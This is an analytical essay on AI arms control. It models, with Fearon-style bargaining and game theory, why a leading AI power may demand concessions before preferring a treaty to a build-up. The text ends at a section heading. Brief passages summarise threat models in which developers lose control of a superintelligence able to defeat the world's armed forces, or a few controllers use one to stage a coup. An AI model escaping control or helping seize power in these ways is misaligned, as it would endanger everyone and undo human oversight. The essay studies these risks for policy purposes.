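# Why a leading power may need concessions to prefer an arms-control treaty over an AI-driven military build-up

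## What a leading power compares when it is offered a treaty

Arms control is diplomacy in which states agree to restrict the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say it aims to reduce instability and the risk of conflict. They extend the term to military artificial intelligence (AI), where it means agreements to limit applications that could seriously endanger the public, strategic deterrence or the global balance of power.

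The standard case for such agreements rests on a shared interest. Schelling (1961), in *The Future of Arms Control*, started from the observation that in military preparations, and even in war, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Potential enemies can therefore work together to make war less likely, to limit it if it comes, or to spend less on preparing for it. In this picture the two sides are alike in that both would rather stop building up their forces than continue, and the difficulty is trusting the other to stop too.

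A state that expects to win an AI race may not want to stop racing. Automating research, arms production and military operations could turn a lead in AI into a large military superiority, and some American politicians already talk as if it would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also cites a 2024 proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. If a government that expects such superiority accepted a treaty freezing the present balance, it would be giving up a future it prefers.

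Nuclear history gives the worry some support. In Fujimoto and Benz's short account, the United States tried to lock in its advantage over the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s, and the era of arms control began only after most of the gap had closed. That is a single rivalry, and other things changed in those years. But Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, also warns against reading negotiations as a sign of goodwill, since states often use them to pursue competitive aims.

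### The least a treaty must give

A state weighing a treaty compares how well it expects to do under the terms with how well it expects to do if nobody signs. The latter is its no-treaty value, the minimum a treaty must offer for the state to accept it.

Suppose two players remain in a card tournament with a $1,000 prize. One holds 60% of the chips, and her opponent suggests that they stop and divide the money by chips, which would give her $600. But she is the better player and thinks she has an 80% chance of winning if they play on. Playing on would cost each of them $50 for another night in a hotel, so her value without a deal is $750 (80% of $1,000, less $50), and she turns down the $600. If he agrees about the odds, his own value without a deal is $150. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives her between $750 and $850 to playing on. This set of terms that both sides prefer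 to no deal is called the bargaining range. To reach it, he must offer her over $150 more than the split by chips. He still gains from doing so, because if she settles for $760, he gets $240 instead of an expected $150. In arms control, the equivalent concession is any treaty term that leaves the leader better off than a plain freeze of the present balance would.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models the general version of this comparison for war. Two states dispute something worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, A will accept no share below *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will let A have no share above *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both states prefer any settlement between these limits to war. Because fighting always costs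 something, this range always exists, provided that there is one true probability of victory, the states do not enjoy gambling, and they can divide the thing in dispute or make up the difference with payments or trades on other issues.

This result does not guarantee that the present balance lies inside the range. A freeze is only one point on the line, and when *p* is far above the leader's present share, the freeze falls outside the range and the leader refuses it, even though better terms exist. Disagreement about the odds can also keep the two sides from seeing the range, or eliminate it. If the weaker card player had thought his chances were even, he would have wanted at least $450. The stronger player would still have wanted $750, and the prize would not have covered both. Fearon makes the same point with two rivals who each feel sure of winning.

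The logic of bargaining over war also applies to a build-up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arming puzzling for the same reason as war: negotiation could reach the same outcome without the expense. The width of Fearon's range equals the costs that the two sides save by settling. With AI, the money saved may be a weak inducement, because private firms in the United States pay most of the bill for AI and expect to profit from it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Such a leader saves its treasury little by stopping, and it also gives up civilian gains. If the bargaining range is wide, most of its width has to come from other costs, above all the dangers of the build-up itself.

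### Three routes from an AI lead to military power

The value the leader places on having no treaty depends on what it thinks AI will do for its armed forces. Automation could help them in three ways, each with different obstacles.

Faster weapons research would give the leader better designs. If AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, and can also help build the next generation of AI systems, a small lead may compound into a large one. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least a 50% chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast as before. Strategists worry that such research could produce ways to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that lets nothing through. These technologies are speculative,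 and a survey of AI researchers is weak evidence about anti-submarine warfare.

Automated arms production would give a state an advantage in quantity. If its factories needed few workers, it could build drones, missiles and ships in numbers that its rival could not match, and replace its losses faster in a long war. Physical constraints limit this route more than the others. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even the most brilliant idea has no effect until it has gone through procurement and production. New mines and shipyards take years to build, however good the software that plans them. Automation might shorten that time too, but a leader that chose this route would depend on robots and supply chains as much as on AI models.

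Automated planning and operations would make a state's existing forces more effective. The US military's plan for connecting its command networks has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". Fujimoto and Benz see AI as central to the second, where it would sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. Defence contractors already offer software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Segal reports that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to support its operations in Iran. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre says he expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, because logistics do not slow it down and AI already operates in software. This route needs the least new hardware, so a leading power would probably benefit from it soonest.

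### Predominance and decisive strategic advantage

The case for concessions requires less superiority than much of the debate about AI assumes. Military predominance means a superiority so large that the rival could not resist the leader's terms with non-nuclear forces alone. A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger condition, in which a state could secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals, including nuclear powers, and keep that position.

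Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a close version of the stronger definition and think it far from clear that any state can meet it. The leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level. Against a large nuclear arsenal, that means disabling or intercepting almost all of it, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Fearon is also doubtful. In later work that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

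Even if the follower's nuclear arsenal stays perfectly safe, a leader that could win any conventional war in the follower's region would have much more bargaining power over disputed territory, shipping lanes and the loyalties of neighbouring states, because the follower could respond only by threatening a nuclear war that would destroy it as well. The value of this predominance depends on how much such threats can deter, which is uncertain. But a fair chance of predominance can be enough to make the leader prefer no treaty to a freeze, so the argument does not require a decisive strategic advantage.

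The stronger idea, a decisive strategic advantage, matters more for the other side. Patell and Guest worry that rivals who merely believe the United States is heading for such an advantage may resort to sabotage or attack to stop it in time. For the leader, that risk also counts against continuing the build-up.

### What different treaties would take away

"A treaty on AI" can mean at least three things, and they cost the leader very different amounts.

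A treaty can cap or ban particular weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty removed a whole class of missiles, and New START capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. An equal ceiling on autonomous drones would deny the leader the advantage of automated production, but the leader would keep its lead in AI and could apply it to weapons the treaty does not cover. Whether the leader objects to a limit depends on the weapon. In a 2022 study for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Scharre and a co-author report the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that countries tend to resist bans on weapons that have proved militarily or strategically useful, and that weapons are difficult to regulate when they offer the only means to some goal.

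Limits on AI development or computing power restrict the underlying technology, so they would slow all three routes at once, and they could hold back medicine and industry too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study one way to enforce such limits, in which a small processor attached to each AI chip would let a state prove to others what the chip has done and what it will be able to do. A freeze on AI development or computing power would preserve the leader's current margin but deny it the growth it was counting on, so the leader's demand for concessions should be strongest for this kind of treaty. Aarne and Petrie observe that a leader may have no interest in such an equal agreement, and that the laggard could then offer concessions to bring it in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests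 that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the two leading states.

Rules of use restrict what commanders may do with weapons without limiting research or arsenals. One proposal that Fujimoto and Benz describe would ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement. Several governments have already given assurances against delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI. The leader gives up little beyond some operational speed, so it might accept a narrow rule without any concession. But such rules are hard to verify, because inspectors have nothing to count when a rule governs how a command post uses its software. The small sacrifice has not made governments eager for a treaty, either. A commentary from the University of Notre Dame complains that a few powerful countries with heavy investments in military AI, including the United States, oppose even discussing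 one.

### The usual leader and follower

Most writers treat the United States as the leader and China as the follower. Segal describes a world with two dominant AI powers, in which the United States has the larger share of computing power, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes an American lead of about seven months.

Others dispute the picture of the United States as the leader in an arms race with China. Rendall and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees an American victory, and they doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence. Scharre sees a competition over adoption rather than an arms race, and notes that AI takes up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. If he is right, the state with the best models may not be the one whose army gets the most out of them. Another complication is that the American lead belongs to companies. Segal recounts how the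 Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what it needs from independent firms, and that rivals may treat those firms as arms of the state anyway. The argument for concessions applies whichever state leads, so if China pulled ahead, Washington would have to consider what to offer it.

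There are four main views of what a leader in this position would do. The first is that the leader expects more from the build-up than from a freeze, so it will sign only if the treaty includes concessions that make up the difference. The second is that the build-up could lead to a disaster for both sides, such as nuclear war or loss of control of AI systems, and that this danger makes a plain freeze the better choice even for the leader. Opponents of any treaty hold that no concession could be large or reliable enough to replace a lead that the leader can keep by not signing. Finally, some analysts think the follower has the leverage, because it can catch up, steal the technology or threaten preventive action, in which case the leader may have to make concessions of its own to get a treaty.

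## The argument that the leader must gain from the treaty

No single author seems to have set out in full the case that a leader will demand more than a freeze on the present balance of power. One can reconstruct it by combining what writers on AI races have claimed about automation and military power with Fearon's account of how states bargain. If the build-up continues, a lead in AI will probably turn into military predominance, and the leader's government expects this. A freeze would hold it to the share of influence it has now, and governments do not sign treaties that leave them worse off than they expect to be without one. So the leader will sign only if the treaty gives it more than a freeze would.

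### From a lead in AI to predominance

The claim that a small lead could become a large military gap is older than today's AI systems. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons as something for governments to control. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong wrote an extended abstract on AI arms races. They first set aside the obvious military uses, arguing that drones and other automated weapons do not greatly upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state that is slightly behind can defend itself or deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

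Shulman and Armstrong worry about the speed of research. A government might launch a crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, that gave it more advanced AI systems than any other state for months or even years, and then use those systems to design better ones. This process of AI improving AI at a growing pace is known as an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could then be many generations of technology behind, until its own explosion began. Shulman and Armstrong think a gap of that size is far more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a lead of a single generation of weapons.

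The argument's evidence that long leads can happen is the years in which the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps run from three to eight years, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. The American lead in AI is probably much shorter, perhaps about seven months, so this step of the argument depends on how much research speeds up. If the leader's research ran at ten times the normal pace, it would make almost six years of ordinary progress in seven months. At twice the normal pace, it would make little more than one year of progress, and a rival that far behind could still fight.

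Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition at best barely matched it in numbers, but had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft. It destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. The war is a fair illustration of what technology can do in a conventional conflict, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from its defeat about how a nuclear power would fare.

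The other half of the claim is about production. Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots can do physical work, the leading economy could grow by tens of per cent a year, and that robot factories could turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal similarly argues that automation lowers costs across logistics and manufacturing, that the larger economy can then spend more on mobilising for war, and that the same AI also improves the weapons. Neither text offers much evidence on how fast this would happen. A paper on international security from OpenAI gives some historical support for the general idea, arguing that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

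Those who urge the United States to race also differ in how much superiority they promise. Aschenbrenner says the advantage would probably be large enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before it could be used. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speaks more modestly of "robust military superiority". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares this phrase with Nick Bostrom's much stronger idea of an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The argument for concessions requires only the modest level of superiority, so it holds even if IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is right that a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

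### Seeing the danger means seeing the prize

A leading power will demand concessions in return for a treaty only if it understands what it would be giving up. Aschenbrenner thinks a government alarmed enough to want a treaty would still care about winning, because any world in which Washington and Beijing take the risks of advanced AI seriously is also one where both realise that "international economic and military predominance is at stake".

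Governments come to fear AI largely by becoming convinced of its power, and the same evidence shows them what the winner would gain. As the leader's wish for safety grows, the concessions it requires for a treaty may therefore grow too, so waiting until governments are frightened will not necessarily make a freeze without concessions more attractive. This link is plausible but not certain. An accident could convince a government that AI systems are hard to control while revealing little about their military value, in which case its fear would grow faster than its ambition.

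Aschenbrenner draws a different conclusion from his own remark. He calls the hope of a safety treaty fanciful, mainly because he thinks breakout would be too easy. That is a problem of cheating, and it would remain even if the leader were satisfied with the terms. Yet later in the same essay he proposes that, once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for non-proliferation and safety norms. The other states would also be accepting lasting American superiority, a very large concession that would leave the United States far better off than a freeze would.

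Shulman and Armstrong think states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons. They argue that merely developing AI capable of an intelligence explosion would expose every state to an accidental catastrophe or to domination by whoever developed it first. A treaty would make both sides safer from accidents, but only the state that expects to lose would gain from protection against domination. The state that expects to win would give up the prospect of dominating the other.

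### What the leader should ask for

A simple model shows how much more than a freeze the leader should want from a treaty. In the model, the two sides divide influence over everything they dispute, which is worth 1 in total. A treaty gives the leader a share *s* and the follower 1 − *s*.

If they do not sign, both race. There is a chance *q* that the race ends in a shared catastrophe, in which case neither side gets any influence and each suffers a further loss *D*. If there is no catastrophe, the leader gets all the influence with chance *p*, and otherwise the follower gets it. Racing reduces the leader's payoff by *c*<sub>L</sub> and the follower's by *c*<sub>F</sub>, whatever the outcome.

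The leader's no-treaty value is therefore its chance of winning without a catastrophe, less the expected harm from a catastrophe, less the cost of racing. It signs if

*s* ≥ (1 − *q*)*p* − *qD* − *c*<sub>L</sub>.

The follower makes the same calculation with its own chance of winning. It signs if

1 − *s* ≥ (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) − *qD* − *c*<sub>F</sub>.

When *q* is zero, the two conditions give Fearon's bargaining range, from *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>F</sub>. The model adds the shared catastrophe and the comparison with a freeze. Readers can also use the model without believing in total victory. If states care only about average outcomes, a leader with an 85% chance of taking everything is in the same position as one certain to end up with 85% of the influence.

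In the base case, the leader has a share of 0.55, which a freeze would preserve. *p* is 0.85, *q* is 0.05, *D* is 1 and each side's cost of racing is 0.05. With *D* at 1, a catastrophe is as much worse than having no influence as total influence is better. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

The leader's chance of winning without a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.85, or 0.8075. Subtracting 0.05 for the expected harm of a catastrophe and another 0.05 for the cost of racing leaves 0.7075. That is the least the leader will accept, and it is 0.1575 more than the leader would get from the freeze. The concession therefore has to be worth almost 16% of all the influence in dispute.

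The follower's chance of winning without a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.15, or 0.1425. After the same two deductions, having no treaty is worth 0.0425 to the follower, so it would sign any treaty that gave the leader up to 0.9575.

| Outcome | Leader gets | Follower gets | Who would sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.7075 | 0.0425 | – |
| Plain freeze | 0.55 | 0.45 | Follower only |
| Smallest concession that works | 0.7075 | 0.2925 | Both, the leader only just |
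| Gain from the treaty split equally | 0.8325 | 0.1675 | Both |
| Largest concession the follower would make | 0.9575 | 0.0425 | Both, the follower only just |

Even the smallest concession that works is painful for the follower, whose share of influence would fall from 0.45 to 0.2925 without any fighting. It should still agree, because it expects the alternative to be much worse. This is hard to explain to a public that can see the present balance but not the forecast, and a government that doubted the forecast would not try to make the case.

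The size of the concession the leader needs also depends on how much it wants to predominate. Fearon notes that the costs in his model are relative to the stakes, so two states that see little to gain from beating each other have large costs even if they expect little damage. Likewise, a leader that would have little use for predominance should see the costs of racing as large relative to what it would gain from predominance, and it should accept a smaller concession.

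### Why a deal still exists

A leader that prefers racing to a freeze may still prefer some other treaty to racing. The width of the bargaining range is the difference between the most the follower would give and the least the leader would take:

[1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + *qD* + *c*<sub>F</sub>] − [(1 − *q*)*p* − *qD* − *c*<sub>L</sub>] = *q* + 2*qD* + *c*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>F</sub>.

In the base case that comes to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.25, all of it wasted by racing. The first term is the 5% chance that the race destroys what the two sides are competing for, the second is an expected harm of 0.05 to each side, and the last two are each side's cost of racing. The two sides can expect a total of 0.75 without a treaty and have 1 to divide with one. As long as racing wastes anything, some division leaves both sides better off.

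The leader's chance of winning, *p*, cancels out of the formula. A higher *p* raises the minimum the leader will accept and the maximum the follower will concede by the same amount, so the range of possible deals moves but does not narrow. At the base-case risks and costs, the leader rejects a plain freeze once *p* exceeds about 0.68, but some deal would exist even if *p* were 1. The argument therefore shows how much the leader must gain from a treaty, but it does not show that a treaty is impossible. That conclusion would need a further argument about trust, verification or politics.

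Fearon makes the corresponding point about war. He says many scholars have thought that a war both sides wanted needs no further explanation, since each government saw the gamble as worth taking despite the likely losses. He replies that this does not explain why the two sides did not find a less damaging settlement beforehand. Similarly, an American official who says that the United States will win the AI race and would be foolish to stop may be right on both counts and still have a reason to ask China what it would concede in return for a treaty.

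Such a deal is possible only if the two sides can transfer influence in suitable amounts, and predominance does not look like something two states can share. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because governments can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. But Fearon admits that such trades have become harder. Nationalism makes it politically difficult for a modern leader to sign away territory, and before the Franco-Prussian War nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. Powell (2006) disputes that indivisibility is an exception even in theory, and argues that a bargaining range still exists when the prize cannot be divided. In any case, a concession to the leader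 in AI would have to consist of particular things, such as limits on forces or access to technology, and whether these could add up to 0.1575 is a practical question.

A wide range also gives the two sides more to haggle over, since the leader wants 0.95 and the follower wants to give 0.71. Fearon argued in later work, summarised in adambrown.info's *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*, that the prospect of a long relationship can make the haggling worse, because each side has more reason to hold out for good terms if it must live with them for longer. A permanent AI treaty might therefore be harder to negotiate than a temporary one, even if both sides would benefit from either.

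### Deadlock, and how a concession removes it

The leader's attitude to a freeze matches what game theorists call Deadlock, a game in which a player would rather both sides raced than both held back. In the example on Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a teaching page on game theory, the players get 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 3, and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, as in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference is that mutual cooperation would leave both players better off than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but worse off in Deadlock.

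A freeze can fail even if only one side prefers mutual racing to it. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) classes as Deadlock any game in which at least one state prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, including games where the two states' preferences differ. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) likewise applies the names of games to the preferences of a single participant. In the base case, the leader values mutual racing at 0.7075 and a freeze at 0.55, so it has Deadlock preferences. The follower values the freeze at 0.45 and mutual racing at 0.0425, so it may sincerely call for a treaty and still fail to get one because the leader prefers to race.

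*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, makes the same observation in a footnote. Its main model gives both sides an equal chance of building superintelligence first. According to the footnote, if one side is the favourite and the chance of disaster is low enough, the race can be a Deadlock for the favourite even when it is not for its rival. The essay dismisses this variation as being of little interest because it does not affect the level of danger at which neither side would want to break a mutual pause. That is fair for that question, but the variation should matter more to someone trying to get the favourite to sign in the first place.

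The distinction matters because different failures have different remedies. Oye applies a saying taught to medical students, "When you hear hoofbeats, think horse before you think zebra", to international conflict, advising analysts to ask whether states have any common interest before asking why they failed to act on it. Better inspections might be enough if the United States and China both wanted a freeze and each feared that the other would cheat. But if the United States did not want the freeze, it would not sign even if inspectors could watch every data centre in both countries.

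Oye adds that under Deadlock, conflict is inevitable and the word "cooperation" has no meaning. Fearon says almost the reverse about war: scholars have widely but wrongly assumed that rational states can be in a deadlock, with no agreement that both prefer to fighting. Oye is describing states that can only choose between racing and one fixed form of restraint, while Fearon is describing states that can change the terms, as states negotiating over AI can. Games like Oye's help explain how states enforce an agreement but not how they settled on its terms, a limitation Fearon also raised in his later work.

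A concession can make mutual restraint worth more to the leader. Oye stresses that governments can adopt strategies to alter the payoffs they face. If a concession raises the treaty's value to the leader from 0.55 to 0.75, the leader prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and the game is no longer Deadlock. It may well become a Prisoner's Dilemma, however. A leader that raced alone and was certain to win would expect 0.85, after the same deductions for catastrophe and cost, so it would have a motive to cheat on the treaty. The concession gives the leader a reason to sign, but the treaty still needs verification.

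### Where the model could mislead

The conclusion that a deal always exists depends heavily on the total being fixed. Shulman and Armstrong point out that AI research brings economic and humanitarian gains as well as weapons, and a treaty that stopped the research would lose those gains. If a strict freeze on AI development deprived each side of civilian benefits worth 0.10, the leader's minimum would rise to 0.8075 and the follower's maximum would fall to 0.8575, shrinking the range of possible deals from 0.25 to 0.05. If each side lost 0.125, the range would vanish, because the treaty would destroy as much value as the race. This counts in favour of treaties that limit particular weapons and leave civilian research alone, or that slow development and share its benefits, as Shulman and Armstrong suggest.

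Attitudes to risk could matter even more. In the model, a sure share of 0.7 and a 70% chance of everything are equally good, but most governments would probably prefer the sure share. If each side's satisfaction rose with the square root of its share, half of the influence would be worth about 71% as much as all of it. With the catastrophe and the racing costs unchanged, the leader would then sign for any share above about 0.50. It would therefore accept the plain freeze without concessions, even though its chance of winning had not changed.

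Caution widens the bargaining range, as Fearon shows, while a taste for gambling narrows it. If each side valued a share by its square, so that half was worth only a quarter of the whole, the leader would demand at least 0.84 and the follower would offer no more than 0.79, so they could not make a deal. Fearon thinks few leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler a possible exception. But a government can come to have similar preferences if it believes that only predominance would make it safe, since it would see little value in a smaller share. Some American talk about winning the race at all costs sounds like this, though it is hard to tell whether the speakers believe it.

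The two sides must also roughly agree on the leader's chance of winning. In the base case, the follower accepts a loss of influence because it, too, thinks the leader has an 85% chance. If the follower put that chance below about 59%, it would refuse even the smallest concession the leader could accept. Fearon argues that rational governments can disagree like this when one has information the other lacks, and that they often cannot resolve the disagreement by talking because each has a motive to mislead.

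His main example of this problem is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese knew better than the Russians how much their army had improved, and they had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses. Most historians of the war think the Japanese would have settled for a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army, and if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, winning would have become harder.

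A leader in AI would have a similar problem. If it tells the follower that its unreleased systems will soon transform warfare, the follower will suspect a bluff, since a higher estimate of *p* would entitle the leader to larger concessions. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it could also show the follower what to copy or defend against. Satellites can count data centres much more easily than they can reveal what the models inside can do.

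In the model, the treaty ends the danger completely and both sides keep it, but real treaties achieve less. If the treaty only halved the chance of catastrophe, from 5% to 2.5%, the leader's minimum share would rise from about 0.71 to 0.75, because the leader would give up the race and still bear some of the risk. A concession that the follower could later take back is also worth less to the leader than it appears at signing. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down for this kind of reason, and the leader in AI expects such a shift.

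## The view that shared danger makes concessions unnecessary

A leader that thinks the build-up is dangerous enough will sign a plain freeze, even if it expects to win. In the base case, the chance *q* of a shared catastrophe was 5%, and the leader valued having no treaty at about 0.71 and a freeze at 0.55. Suppose *q* is 20% and nothing else changes. The leader's chance of winning without a catastrophe is then 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68. Subtracting 0.20 for the expected harm of a catastrophe and 0.05 for the cost of racing leaves 0.43. The freeze is now worth 0.12 more to the leader than the race, so the follower does not have to offer concessions.

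The leader changes its mind when *q* reaches about 13.5%. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is its present share, the threshold is

*q* = (*p* − *s*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>) / (*p* + *D*),

which in the base case is 0.25 / 1.85. Greater confidence in victory raises the threshold, but only so far: a leader certain to win would still prefer the freeze if *q* exceeded 20%. The harm *D* can move the threshold much further. The base case sets *D* at 1, which seems low for human extinction. If *D* were 9, the leader would need no concession once *q* passed about 2.5%.

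### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race might reply that the danger is far below 20%. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing makes this reply hard to sustain. They describe that case as assuming that the first state to build superintelligence gains a military advantage large enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would be true if these assumptions held, without defending the assumptions themselves.

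An American project would make war more likely, because a nuclear-armed rival that understood the stakes would see it as a threat to its existence and might gamble on a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman look for ways to avoid this danger and find that each one weakens the case for racing. If China does not understand the stakes, the United States has nobody to race against. Secrecy would help, but the project would need so much construction and electricity that China would probably notice. China might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

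A race would also make loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that only very fast progress could give one country an advantage over every other army, because rivals could match or disrupt slow progress. Such progress would leave researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control, and a race would draw money and people away from that work. If those methods failed, developers would lose control of a system able to defeat the world's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but argue that the case for racing implies a higher risk.

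Even a system that stayed under control could end American democracy. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Congress and the public would also have little chance to set limits on a hurried, secret project. This would harm the nation, but the officials who decide whether to race may not see it as a harm, since some of them would gain the power.

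Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do so, and by racing if it does not. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these last two payoffs.)

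Their own example shows how much the decision to build depends on trust. An American government on the verge of building superintelligence estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds despite the risk to humanity. A treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision.

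In this example, states are assumed to want security rather than dominance, so the United States gains nothing from winning except safety from China. If the leader in the base case likewise cared only about keeping its present share, and so valued total influence at no more than 0.55, it would value the race at about 0.42 even with no risk of catastrophe. It would then sign a freeze at any level of danger. The argument for concessions therefore depends on the leader wanting more than it has, as great powers often do.

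A leader can also expect steady AI progress to bring it conventional military predominance without expecting the explosive progress that makes control so difficult. Katzke and Futerman would answer that rivals can keep pace with steady progress. That is possible, but doubting it is enough for a leader to turn down a freeze. Their better answer is that the treaty they want is narrow. The United States could give up superintelligence and still pursue a general technological lead over China, so it would give up less than under a complete freeze on AI.

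### When the race becomes a Stag Hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a simple test of when trust is enough. In its main model, a side gains *W* if it wins the race and keeps control of its superintelligence, and loses *W* if its rival does so. With probability *q*, the winner loses control and both sides suffer a much larger loss *H*. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that races alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qH*. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, so the possible gain and loss of *W* cancel out and each expects −*qH*.

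The table sets *W* at 10 and *H* at 90, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| What a side does | Its payoff if *q* is 5% | Its payoff if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does the other | 0 | 0 |
| Races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Races, and so does the other | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pauses while the other races | −14 | −26 |

At 5% this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since racing alone yields 5 and pausing together yields 0. At 20% it is a Stag Hunt, a game named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A side that is sure the other will pause has no reason to race, because racing alone would yield −10. But if it expects the other to race, it should still race, because racing would yield −18 and pausing −26.

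The change comes when *q* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *H*), which is 10% with these numbers. The threshold is as high as 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. He reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the slower side could never retaliate. A harder problem, raised in a reader's comment below the essay, is that a decision-maker who hoped superintelligence would end ageing might value winning very highly. The essay's author doubts that government officials are thinking about that.

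This threshold concerns racing against an opponent who has paused, so it doesn't depend on a side's odds of winning. Those odds do affect whether a side wants a mutual pause, which is why the essay has a footnote about a favourite in Deadlock. If one side in the table had an 85% chance of winning, it would be in Deadlock whenever *q* was below about 7%.

The leader in the base case goes through the same stages, assuming that a side racing alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. When *q* is below 13.5%, the leader is in Deadlock. Between 13.5% and 20%, it would sign a freeze but would gain by secretly breaking it. Above 20%, it is no longer tempted to cheat. The follower has a smaller share to protect, so it stays tempted until *q* reaches 25%. Between 13.5% and 25%, therefore, the leader would sign without concessions, but the freeze would still need inspections.

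### How racing raises the danger

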